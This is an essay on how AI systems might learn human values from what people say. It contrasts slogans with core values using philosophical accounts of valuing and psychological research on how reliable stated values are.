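# Learning values from what people say: slogans, core values and levels of abstraction

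## What does it mean for an AI to learn values from what people say?

Value learning is the task of inferring what people care about from evidence, so that an AI system can act on it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explained why it tends to fail when programmers write the goal down themselves. Suppose a very capable machine has the goal of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, because the people who set it would never think to mention kidnapping. Soares compared the task to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write a good rule for what a cat looks like, so programmers train a system on examples, and perhaps they could do the same for what people value.

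A system that knew a person's values perfectly would still need some account of when to act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) pointed out that people want things that harm them, sometimes want to harm others, and may hope for less because they live in deprivation. Value learning deals with the earlier question of what the person values.

### Choices, ratings and statements

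Most of the research infers people's values from their choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which a person's recorded actions would have been the best available. Many reward functions usually fit the same record. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

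A second limit of choices is that they show what people value only in situations they have actually faced, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. Gabriel notes that emergencies, where a great deal may be at stake, are rare. De Font-Reaulx calls this limit the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had to make a choice that shows it. The problem grows with the power of the system. Software that picks the next song only needs to predict its user's attitude to songs, but a system that could affect almost anything would need to predict attitudes to almost anything.

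The second kind of evidence is ratings of what an AI system produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots to suit people, raters pick the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions become the reward in further training. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a pick does not show why the rater made it, how strongly they felt, or whether they were judging for themselves or for the public good. They give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its raters had to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training then combined all three into a single score.

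Statements can help where choices and ratings fall short, because a person can give reasons and can talk about a flood, a war or a technology that does not exist yet. To find out what people say when they can answer freely, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. Many answers contained conditions that no choice between two outputs could express, such as that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

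In the same answers, truthfulness was the most common request, at 49% of respondents, but those who explained it meant different things. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted all sides of a dispute, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. A system built to satisfy the first group could easily annoy the third. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they probably reflect what came to mind first. When two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers by the values expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful readers agree only moderately about which value a sentence expresses, a machine reading the same sentence has no clear correct answer to learn from.

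Learning a value also involves more than naming it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means in a particular domain from how much weight a particular person gives it. Two drivers may agree about which route is safest and still choose differently because one cares more about arriving early. The paper's method starts from a ready-made list of values and learns their meanings and weights from behaviour and comparisons, in simulations of firefighting and route choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues know of no proposal that yet addresses the whole value learning problem.

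### Preferences, goals, norms, rules and values

People use "values" loosely for several things that a learning system has to keep apart. One shopper can supply an example of each.

A shopper ranks the tomatoes at the market stall above those in the supermarket. This is a preference, a ranking of one option above another with no reason attached. She wants to spend less than forty dollars on food this week, which is a goal, a result she is trying to bring about. People in her town expect one another to pay the stallholder's price without haggling. This is a norm, a shared expectation about behaviour in a community. She tells herself never to buy fruit that came by air. This is a rule, an instruction that fixes what to do in a class of cases, and she can follow it whether or not anyone else does. She also cares that the people who grow food near her can live decently from it. This is a value,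 and it could explain why she prefers the stall's tomatoes and is willing to pay full price for them.

The gap between preference and value matters most for machine learning, because most systems collect preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can stand in for them, but make a poor final target.

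Norms and values are more closely related. IPBES's *norms*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, describes norms as rules about accepted behaviour that support a society's underlying values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes the two by generality, since norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, while values apply across situations. His *Basic Human Values* describes values as general, desirable goals that differ in importance and guide a person's life.

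Schwartz's theory sorts such goals into ten basic values, a list that many later studies use. Self-direction is independent thought and action. Stimulation is novelty and challenge, and hedonism is pleasure for oneself. Achievement is success by social standards, and power is status and control over people and resources. Security is safety and stability, conformity is avoiding actions that upset others or go against their expectations, and tradition is respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. Benevolence is care for the people one deals with often, and universalism extends that care to all people and to nature. The ten values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and opposites tend to conflict. For example, pursuing personal success (achievement) often gets in the way of helping a friend (benevolence). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67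 nations, though people differ widely in how they rank the ten.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that one-word values such as "freedom" have too little content to shape a model's behaviour. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

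### Intrinsic and instrumental value

Taylor's definition relies on an old philosophical distinction. Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. This is good because their needs are met, which is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer has to be that something is just good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The Encyclopedia also uses a broader term than instrumental value, extrinsic value, which includes things that are good as signs, such as test results that show a patient is healthy but do nothing to make the patient healthy.

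For value learning, what counts is where a particular person's chain of reasons ends. De Font-Reaulx gives this a simple formula. Write r(o) for the value a person places on an outcome o for its own sake. The total value of o to that person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other outcomes xᵢ that o affects. Impact is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to how well they can expect each of those outcomes to turn out.

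De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. To put numbers on it, suppose she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the shot is worth 6 to her, even though r for the shot itself is zero. If she found out she was immune without it, the shot would be worth nothing to her, but a system that had recorded only "Miriam likes vaccinations" would keep booking them.

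The link between the shot and the flu lets a listener predict Miriam's attitude to cases she has never faced, such as a new nasal spray that works better. De Font-Reaulx thinks people use such links all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but feels sure that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and nearly everyone cares about health. An ordinary utility function only scores outcomes, so it can't represent the link. People can express it in a sentence with "because", and this may be the best argument for listening to them as well as watching them.

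### "Buy local"

People often say what they value without saying why. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who are asked about their values usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. A slogan is a short, repeatable phrase that declares a position or allegiance without giving the reason for it. Edelman and colleagues mention "Family Values" and "Abolish the Police", and note that such phrases can mark membership of a tribe or serve as shorthand for a complex position.

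Suppose someone tells an AI shopping assistant, "Buy local." They may want their neighbours to keep their livelihoods, or they may want less pollution from transport. They may also say it because people in their circle say it and they want to belong. In Schwartz's terms, these motives correspond very roughly to benevolence, universalism and conformity. A speaker can have more than one of them at once, and may never have worked out which.

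For many purchases the motive makes no difference, since carrots from the farm down the road satisfy all three. But it matters when a neighbour roasts and sells coffee beans shipped from overseas, because buying from her supports a local livelihood but does little to reduce transport. Buying from a highly automated farm nearby, owned by a company in another city, reduces transport but mostly doesn't support local livelihoods. And if the motive is belonging, what matters may be whether the speaker's friends would count the purchase as local. An AI therefore first has to work out which value is behind the slogan, and it needs more than the slogan to do that.

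Even if the system has learned that the speaker's motive is pollution, it still has to work out the level of abstraction, meaning how general the value is. The speaker might care about truck miles, all the pollution their food causes, or nature as a whole. Suppose that growing a winter tomato in a heated greenhouse nearby burns more fuel than trucking one from a warm field far away. Someone who cares strictly about truck miles should get the greenhouse tomato, while someone who cares about pollution from food should get the field tomato. "Protect nature" is broad enough to cover both cases, but the system would need a good deal more reasoning to choose a tomato on that basis.

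The third problem is knowing where the value applies. The speaker said "Buy local" about groceries, or perhaps about nothing in particular. If the speaker cares about neighbours' livelihoods, the value probably extends to hiring a plumber, but if the concern is truck miles, it has little to do with downloading software. If a child needs a medicine that only a foreign factory makes, almost any speaker would want the system to order it, whatever their reason for saying "Buy local". The value might still be relevant in that case but give way to a more urgent one.

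Mistakes on any of these points lead to wrong actions in cases the speaker never considered. One such mistake is taking the words literally. A shopping system that did this would leave the child without medicine. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, and an artificial agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept scoring points by circling forever without finishing the race.

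Generalising too far is harder to notice, because the system may look right for a long time. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on the photographs its makers had held back for testing but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, and the classifier had learned to tell dark images from bright ones. Similarly, a shopping system could learn "short distance" from a person who meant "my neighbours". It could fill vegetable orders correctly all summer, then drop the neighbour who roasts coffee in the autumn because the beans come from far away.

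As a safeguard, Soares proposes that the system notice where its evidence runs out and ask. Part of the difficulty remains, because the system could ask endless questions that no one cares about. Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and reaches what matters only after its operators have lost interest. With "Buy local", a question about carrots would teach the system nothing, while a question about the coffee would at least distinguish a concern for livelihoods from a concern about transport.

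## What separates a slogan from a core value?

A core value is something that a person cares about for its own sake and that explains several of their narrower commitments. A person can have both a core value and a slogan for it, like a marcher who chants a phrase and has also given up a career for what it stands for. Another marcher may chant the same phrase without holding the value. They differ in why they say it and what they would do to act on it.

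### What slogans do

Suppose Nadia has a sign in her window that reads "Defund the Police", and her neighbour Paul has one that reads "Abortion is Murder". Klingefjord and colleagues cite both phrases as examples of ideological statements, meant to justify one social or political order over another. That describes the position each phrase supports, but Nadia and Paul may be using them in several ways.

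Each sign shows passers-by which side the household is on, even if nobody inside could defend what it says. A sign can also be shorthand for a worked-out position. Nadia may want to move part of the police budget to crisis teams and housing while keeping the detectives, but people who don't know that plan may think she wants no police at all. Paul's sign may stand for an argument that a human life begins at conception and that deliberately killing an innocent human being is murder.

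Sometimes a slogan states a conclusion without the reason for it, so people with quite different reasons can share it. A socialist who wants the money for housing and a libertarian who distrusts armed officials could both carry Nadia's sign. A slogan may also be a rule that protects something else. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report from Klingefjord's group on the same trial with 500 Americans, discusses how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The rule "Talk to the local religious leader" may be meant to ensure that she has wise mentors who know her.

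Paul's sign could serve all of these purposes at once, and he could still mean every word. Few people compose their own statements of what matters to them. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in an essay reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), observed that questioning one's deepest commitments is difficult and painful, and that it is much easier to adopt the formulas "going the rounds of our milieu or society". Someone who adopts such a formula may be sincere without having examined their own commitments very far.

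A system that stores a phrase as plain text doesn't record whether the speaker used it as a slogan or to express a core value. Edelman and colleagues warn that such a system can be captured by whoever controls how the public understands the phrase. To tell these uses apart, the system would need to test whether a speaker values what the slogan seems to express, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of valuing that can supply such a test.

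### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, also in Watson's anthology, compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. He calls the other addict a wanton because, though he may plan cleverly to get the drug, he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the craving.

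This suggests testing a slogan by asking whether the speaker wants the concern behind it to prevail when it conflicts with something else. Suppose Nadia hears a break-in next door and calls the police. If she then wishes her worry about armed officers had stopped her, she is like the unwilling addict, and the worry is a real commitment that she failed to act on. If the worry never crossed her mind, her sign may be only a way to show which group she belongs to, though she may also have a plan under which the police still answer burglaries. Paul faces a similar test if his frightened teenage daughter is pregnant and he feels a strong desire to help her end the pregnancy. What he does matters less here than whether he wants to act on that desire or on his opposition to abortion.

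In later work Frankfurt wrote about caring, which lasts longer than a single choice. People who care about something stand to lose when it goes badly, and they would try to revive their concern if it began to fade. A listener could therefore ask whether Paul would be relieved or troubled if abortion no longer bothered him in ten years.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is just to desire to desire it. The definition raises questions such as who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Lewis's answer to the second is, roughly, that conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully as they can. On this view value depends on human attitudes, but people can still be wrong about it because they may not have imagined the thing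 fully enough.

By Lewis's test, Nadia would have to picture both the frightened driver at a traffic stop and the shopkeeper whose emergency call goes unanswered. Paul would have to picture both the child who might have been born and the woman who must carry a pregnancy she dreads. If they still wanted to want what they demand on their signs, that would be evidence of a value. The test is demanding, and a slogan makes it easier to avoid because it usually brings only one of the two pictures to mind.

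Both accounts have trouble with conformity. An example from *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) shows why, although the paper uses it for another purpose. Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wants to want it, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. In the same way, Nadia might feel safer whenever a patrol car passes but wish she didn't, because all her new friends want the police gone. Paul might join a congregation, feel nothing much about embryos, and wish he felt what the others feel. Nadia and Paul would both have the right second-order desire, but their slogans would still be badges of group membership, so a listener has to ask why they want to want what the slogan calls for.

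### Valuing and merely wanting

Gary Watson had raised a more general form of this problem. A second-order desire is just another desire, and a person may not care whether it prevails over their other desires. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) argues that valuing differs from wanting because it comes from a judgement about what is good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, but she doesn't value the child's drowning at all and gives the urge no weight when she considers what to do.

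Watson adds that nobody can tell from what a person wants whether the want rests on a value. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. Slogans pose a similar difficulty, since Nadia's sign has the same three words however she came to put it up.

One of those sources is upbringing. Watson describes a person who has learned to think that divorce is always to be avoided, and who remains averse to it despite seeing no reason to stay married. By Watson's account, this aversion is not one of the person's values, because they don't judge divorce to be wrong, even though they may say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty when they act against the aversion. Moral language and guilt are therefore weak evidence of a value, and the word "murder" doesn't make "Abortion is Murder" any better evidence of one.

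Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. He also requires some connection to action, so if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in the right circumstances, that would count against their having it. These two conditions suggest asking the speaker at a calm time whether they would still defend the position, and then looking for some effect on their life.

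The timing matters because, according to Watson, a strong desire can influence what people judge to be good while they feel it. Nadia may have put up her sign in the week she watched a video of a police killing, and Paul after a moving sermon, so a listener could ask them again some months later. As for action, Nadia might go to budget hearings or learn to calm a neighbour in crisis, and Paul might give money to a home for young mothers. One lapse would be weak evidence that they don't hold the value, since Watson's account is meant to allow for people who act against their values. It would be stronger evidence if they had opportunities for years and were never even tempted to act.

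This test is the best so far at exposing a badge, because it depends on where the attitude came from. But it disadvantages people who aren't good with words. Watson admits that the idea that most people have an articulate conception of the good is "something of a fiction", and relies instead on the long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

### Judging what is worth wanting

Taylor gives articulation a different role. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces Taylor's term "strong evaluation" to the essay in Watson's anthology, "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Taylor revised the following year as "What Is Human Agency?". Someone who puts off lunch to swim first is weighing one pleasure against another, and gives up the earlier lunch only because the two happen to clash. But someone who refuses to run away because running would be cowardly judges the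 desire to run unworthy in itself, even if they could act on it without giving up anything else. Strong evaluation is this ranking of desires as noble or base, or as parts of a better or worse kind of life.

A listener can ask someone who uses a slogan what would be wrong with a person who didn't care about it. If Nadia answers that crisis teams cost less per call than patrols, she is weighing costs, and new figures could change her mind. If she says that living under armed watch degrades people, and that she would be a coward to look away because her own street is quiet, she is evaluating strongly. Paul might say that fewer births will strain the pension system, but the listener would learn little about him from that compared with hearing him say that a society which disposes of its weakest members is callous and that he would think less of himself if he got used to it.

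Taylor also argues that people can't create such evaluations just by choosing them. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who must choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice without grounds could settle the matter. Taylor replies that if the young man's choice created the two obligations, he could end his agony at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer applied. He faces a real dilemma because he can't do this. People can drop a badge this way when they change their friends, and they would then have no further obligation to it.

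In Taylor's view, people's deepest evaluations are the ones they find hardest to put into words and most easily get wrong. If so, core values are difficult to learn from what people say. A ready phrase is not evidence of a deep value, and someone who hesitates and contradicts herself may be closer to a core value than someone who answers at once.

Putting what someone cares about into words can also change it. Taylor's example is a man who struggles against overeating and sees it as a matter of dignity. A friend persuades him that it is really about cholesterol and the pleasures he will miss if he is ill. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor says the desire has become a different kind of motivation. A listener who offers Nadia or Paul a new account of what they care about may change it in the same way, and may then take their agreement as proof that the account was right all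 along.

### One word, several values

Nadia and Paul could both put up a sign that reads "Every Life is Precious". She would mean people who die in police custody, and he would mean the unborn. They would agree on the words and perhaps on something more, but they would not have the same value.

Philosophers describe this as a shared concept with rival conceptions. In 1956 W. B. Gallie wrote about "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly with good arguments on several sides. Each side claims to have the best account of something they all recognise, so they aren't simply confused about the word. John Rawls made the distinction between concept and conception precise for justice. People with different conceptions of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper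 balance between competing claims. They can agree because the concept leaves open what counts as arbitrary or proper, and each conception fills that in differently.

Ronald Dworkin describes a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind but doesn't mean to limit the instruction to them. If a child later shows him that something he had never considered is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it. He has asked for fairness, and his own conception of it is only his best attempt so far. Other speakers mean their own conception. If Nadia tells an assistant to put "community safety" first and it recommends more patrols, she would probably not accept that it had obeyed her, however good its argument.

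Agreement on a phrase is a poor measure of agreement on a value, especially if the phrase is vague. Klingefjord and colleagues give examples from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier exercise in drafting rules for a chatbot with the public. One statement it recorded as a shared value was that the AI "should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can accept that, because it fits any view of what the right thing is.

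Disagreement on a phrase can also mislead, because people on opposite sides may want some of the same things. The Meaning Alignment Institute cites a World Values Survey statement that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The Institute suggests that people's reasons would reveal much more agreement than their answers do, but the survey can't confirm this prediction because it records who agrees but not why.

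### When the rule is the value

Some speakers may have no deeper value behind their slogan, though all of these accounts encourage a listener to look for one. A believer might say "Do not kill" and hold to it because God commanded it. A listener might write down that she values human life. But someone who values human life might kill one person to save five, and the believer would not. The listener has replaced the believer's commitment with one she would reject when the two conflict.

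Secular commitments can have the same form. A civil libertarian may hold that the state must never torture, regardless of whether torture yields useful information or how much suffering it causes overall. A system that recorded only "dislikes suffering" could recommend torture to prevent an attack that would cause more suffering.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied commitments like these, which he called sacred values. A community treats such values as having infinite or transcendent worth, so its members refuse to trade them for ordinary goods. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2000, people objected to weighing a life against money but not to weighing one life against another. They read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's expensive liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs, and they thought worse of him if he deliberated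 for a long time, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys would get the only available liver, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

A search for a deeper value can leave out what matters most to people without anyone noticing. Klingefjord and colleagues set the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a value that one of their participants expressed, helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A retired teacher with no religion could fit that description, so it misses the main point for a believer who thinks the leader speaks with God's authority. The researchers also set "Pro-choice" beside the value of encouraging a person to choose for herself with no other agenda. That value can guide how a chatbot talks to her, which was the purpose of the exercise, but it leaves out whether the law may forbid her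 choice, which many people who call themselves pro-choice care about most.

The person looking for the value behind a slogan is another source of error. Knobe reports that when people judge which part of someone belongs to their "true self", they tend to pick the part they consider good. They count Sandra's craving for heroin as foreign to her when she wishes it away, but they tend to count her aversion to heroin as truly hers even when she wishes that away. This suggests that a listener who looks for the "real" value behind a slogan will tend to find one the listener approves of. A secular interviewer may interpret obedience to a priest as a desire for mentorship, and a devout one may interpret a demand for autonomy as a longing for order. Knobe's finding is about how people judge others, so it doesn't show that Frankfurt or Watson is wrong about what valuing is.

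The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes part of this in a footnote: "There is not always an underlying value beneath a rule." It adds that in such cases its chatbot tends to find something else that really matters to the user. That may be useful to know, but it is not what the user said, and a user who is glad to see it written down may still care more about the rule.

### Separating a stance from its reasons

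The reply to this objection is that many people have a reason for their stance, and that the reason can be separated from the stance. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that conflicts between values are often illusory because one side's "value" is really a slogan, and the value that led someone to adopt it may not conflict with anything the other side cares about. In their trial, people who began with more ideological statements were no less likely to say that the values they ended up with expressed what they cared about. This counts against the suspicion that the interview talks such people out of their views. But a believer could honestly agree that "wise mentors" expresses something they care about and still think that obedience comes first, so the result can't show that the interview preserved everything that mattered to them.

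A better test is to describe a case in which the proposed reason is satisfied without the stance, and ask whether the speaker would accept it. Suppose a listener thinks Nadia wants to defund the police so that fewer people suffer violence. The listener could describe a city that keeps its full police budget, but where officers almost never use force and residents feel safe. If Nadia would be content with that, cutting the budget was a means to reducing violence. If she would still want to cut it because she thinks nobody should hold that kind of armed power over others, then either the listener had the wrong reason or the stance itself is close to a core value.

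The listener could ask Paul to choose between a law that bans abortion but leaves the number of abortions unchanged and a policy that keeps abortion legal but halves the number. If he chooses the policy, he mainly wants fewer deaths. If he chooses the ban, he may think the law must never permit what he regards as killing, whatever the effect on the number. A system that acted for him would need to know which answer he gave, though neither is more sincere than the other.

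In terms of de Font-Reaulx's formula, the question is whether the person would still value the stance if it didn't affect anything else they want. If Paul would want the ban even if it prevented no abortions and had no other benefit, he gives it some value for its own sake.

Some speakers will refuse to answer. Paul may say that he doesn't bargain over murder, and Nadia that she won't discuss a friendlier occupation. Tetlock's work suggests that people with a sacred value would react this way because they find even considering the exchange offensive. But someone who is only displaying loyalty also has a reason to refuse, particularly when friends are listening. It may help to ask in private, and to ask about a conflict between two sacred things, as in the case of the two boys. Paul might be willing to talk about a pregnancy that threatens the mother's life, and Nadia about a neighbour whose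 violent husband is at the door. Their answers could show where each commitment stops and what it is for. If a person says that it has no further purpose, a system should be able to record the rule itself as the value and stop looking for a deeper one.

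## How far do stated values reveal what people care about?

The philosophers' tests for a core value all rely on what people say when asked what they value and why. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how reliable those answers are, often by changing one thing about the situation and seeing whether the answers change.

### Values that people rarely question

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied cultural truisms, beliefs that almost everyone in a society shares and almost nobody has had to defend. One was that it is good to brush your teeth every day. In the Opinion Science podcast interview *Values with Greg Maio*, the psychologist Greg Maio recalls McGuire's finding that people agreed strongly with such beliefs but often couldn't justify them, and that a paragraph or two of counterargument could quickly change their minds.

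*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) tested whether values are truisms, meaning beliefs that people hold with few reasons to support them. Going over the reasons for a value may change it if the person has few, but should have little effect if they already have good ones. In the first of three experiments, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not supplied arguments supporting the values. This suggests that the values changed because people lacked reasons for them, not just because they had thought about them.

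The third experiment found the same effect across people with a range of traits. A rating that captures what someone cares about should predict their attitudes on related matters. Among high self-monitors in this experiment (people who adjust what they say and do to suit their company), ratings made after the analysis predicted those attitudes less well than ratings made before it. Other people's ratings did not get worse. So an interviewer who asks "why?" and gets a revised answer can't assume that the revision is an improvement.

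People may still care a great deal about a value they can't explain. Maio expected people to hold on to equality even without good arguments for it, and he tested this by writing a two-page attack on it. He recalls that ratings of equality moved by roughly 30% to 50%. The attack did not move participants who had a chance to think through the arguments beforehand. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes a later experiment by another group. In that experiment, an attack on equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. People had apparently based some of their opinions on a value they could hardly defend.

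Thinking about the reasons for a value can also make people more likely to act on it. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) asked some participants to think about why they valued equality and only reminded others of the value. All of them then took part in a minimal group experiment, which tests whether people favour their own group even when groups are assigned arbitrarily. Those who had thought about their reasons treated the groups more equally. In a second experiment, people who had considered their reasons for valuing helpfulness were later more helpful than people who had only rated their warm feelings about it.

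Asking people about their values can make them more likely to act on them. This is good news for anyone who wants people to live by their values, but it complicates measurement. Suppose an interviewer asks Nadia why she cares about her neighbours' safety, and the next day she helps one of them. The interviewer might conclude that the interview measured her values well, even though it partly caused her to help.

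### Values as justification

People can also cite a value because it supports a position they already hold. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) reviews the evidence for this. In an earlier study by Kristiansen and Zanna, university students gave their views on abortion on demand and on allowing nuclear weapons in Canada. The students then ranked 18 values, such as freedom and equality, by importance as guiding principles in their lives and, separately, by relevance to each issue.

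Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both ranked a world at peace as the most relevant value, but supporters thought national security was more relevant than opponents did. Similarly, supporters of abortion rights thought freedom was more relevant to abortion than opponents did. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how important each value was to each student. Paul might therefore value freedom as much as any supporter of abortion rights and still say that it has little relevance to abortion.

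Dickinson's study of pay shows more directly that people's decisions can reveal more about their priorities than the reasons they give. Undergraduates recommended wage changes to make pay fair across seven jobs, then justified their recommendations in writing. The recommendations followed the students' own values, so those who cared more about equality recommended more equal pay. But the values they cited in their justifications were largely unrelated to their own priorities and came from the public debate about wages.

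People on opposite sides of an issue can also give the same value as their reason. Students who supported capital punishment were more likely than neutral students to see it as a way of protecting human life. People who favour nuclear weapons often see national security as a means to peace, and Kristiansen and Zanna suggest that this keeps them from feeling any conflict between the two. A system that recorded only "cares about peace" would group them with people who favour disarmament.

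These studies can't show which came first, the attitude or the view of which values are relevant. A student might see abortion as a question of freedom and support it for that reason. The study of abortion and nuclear weapons favours this more charitable interpretation in one respect: only low self-monitors called the values that suited their side more relevant, and other research had found that low self-monitors base their attitudes on their values more than most people do. Kristiansen and Zanna conclude that people use values both to reach their attitudes and to defend them, and that researchers should ask when each happens.

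People are even less reliable about what their rivals value. Kristiansen compared gay men, lesbians active mainly in the gay movement, and lesbians active mainly in the women's movement, who tended to view gay men unfavourably. All three groups ranked the 18 values very similarly. But when the women's movement group guessed how gay men would rank them, their guesses bore no resemblance to their own rankings. Critics' accounts of a group's values may therefore mostly reflect their conflict with that group.

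### Party cues and answers for show

If people borrow values from public argument, the values they express should depend on who is making the argument. Goren, Federico and Kittilson tested this in *Source Cues, Partisan Identities, and Political Value Expression* (2009), using experiments in a national survey. They measured support for equal opportunity, self-reliance, moral traditionalism and moral tolerance, and told some respondents which party stood behind these values. The party labels changed how much support people expressed. The opposing party's label had more effect than that of the respondent's own party, and the shifts were larger in people whose liberal or conservative identity reinforced their party loyalty. The labels also made people's answers on the four values fit together more closely, so respondents looked more ideologically consistent.

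Those four values are political, whereas Schwartz's ten basic values are meant to apply in every part of life. Kim (2023), in the dissertation chapter *The Political Is Personal*, found that party cues also shift people's positions on Schwartz's values. Cues from the opposing party were again stronger than cues from a person's own party, and cues that named party leaders were stronger than cues that named only a party. Dislike of the leader may explain some of this. People who distance themselves from a value because a politician they detest holds it may still live by it.

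In four studies, Cohen's *Party Over Policy* found that people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on which party they believed supported it. The policy's content and their own ideology mattered far less. The party's position also changed the moral meaning that people saw in the policy, so a participant could have sincerely given a moral reason that came from the party label. Participants denied that their party had influenced them, but thought that other people, especially their opponents, were influenced by theirs.

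NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues decide their opinion, but encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. People also differ in how open they are to such cues. In an interview on Niskanen Center's *How Political Values and Social Influence Drive Polarization*, the political scientist Elizabeth Connors says she found that people who monitor how others see them will endorse values when they hear them from political elites.

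People may change what they profess without changing what they believe. Survey researchers use the term expressive responding for answers people give to show support for their side or contempt for the other. *Political Conformity* distinguishes compliance, in which people only go along outwardly, from internalisation, in which they come to believe what the group believes, and requires evidence of internalisation before counting a change as conformity of belief. The party-cue experiments on values measured what people professed, so they could have detected either compliance or internalisation.

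Researchers can partly correct for partisan answers to factual questions by paying a small amount for each correct answer. The gap between the parties tends to narrow when they do, which suggests that some of the wrong answers expressed support for a party rather than belief. Researchers can't use this method for "How important is equality to you?", because only the respondent can know the correct answer. The best a listener can do is ask again without the party label, or look for something the person has given up for the value.

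### Defending answers they never gave

Some experiments test whether people notice when someone reverses their stated views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The others rated statements that applied the same principles to current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

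The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of the statements after participants had rated them. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying those statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly opposed email surveillance now appeared to strongly support it. The experimenter read the reversed position aloud and asked the participant to explain it.

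Participants caught just under half of the reversals, even counting the times they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of them missed at least one of the two. Researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals. Those with extreme ratings on a particular statement did better, but still missed almost a third.

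People were about as likely to notice reversals in statements of abstract principle as in concrete opinions on the news, except that politically active people were better at spotting changes to statements about current issues. So a system can't assume that general value statements are more or less secure than specific ones.

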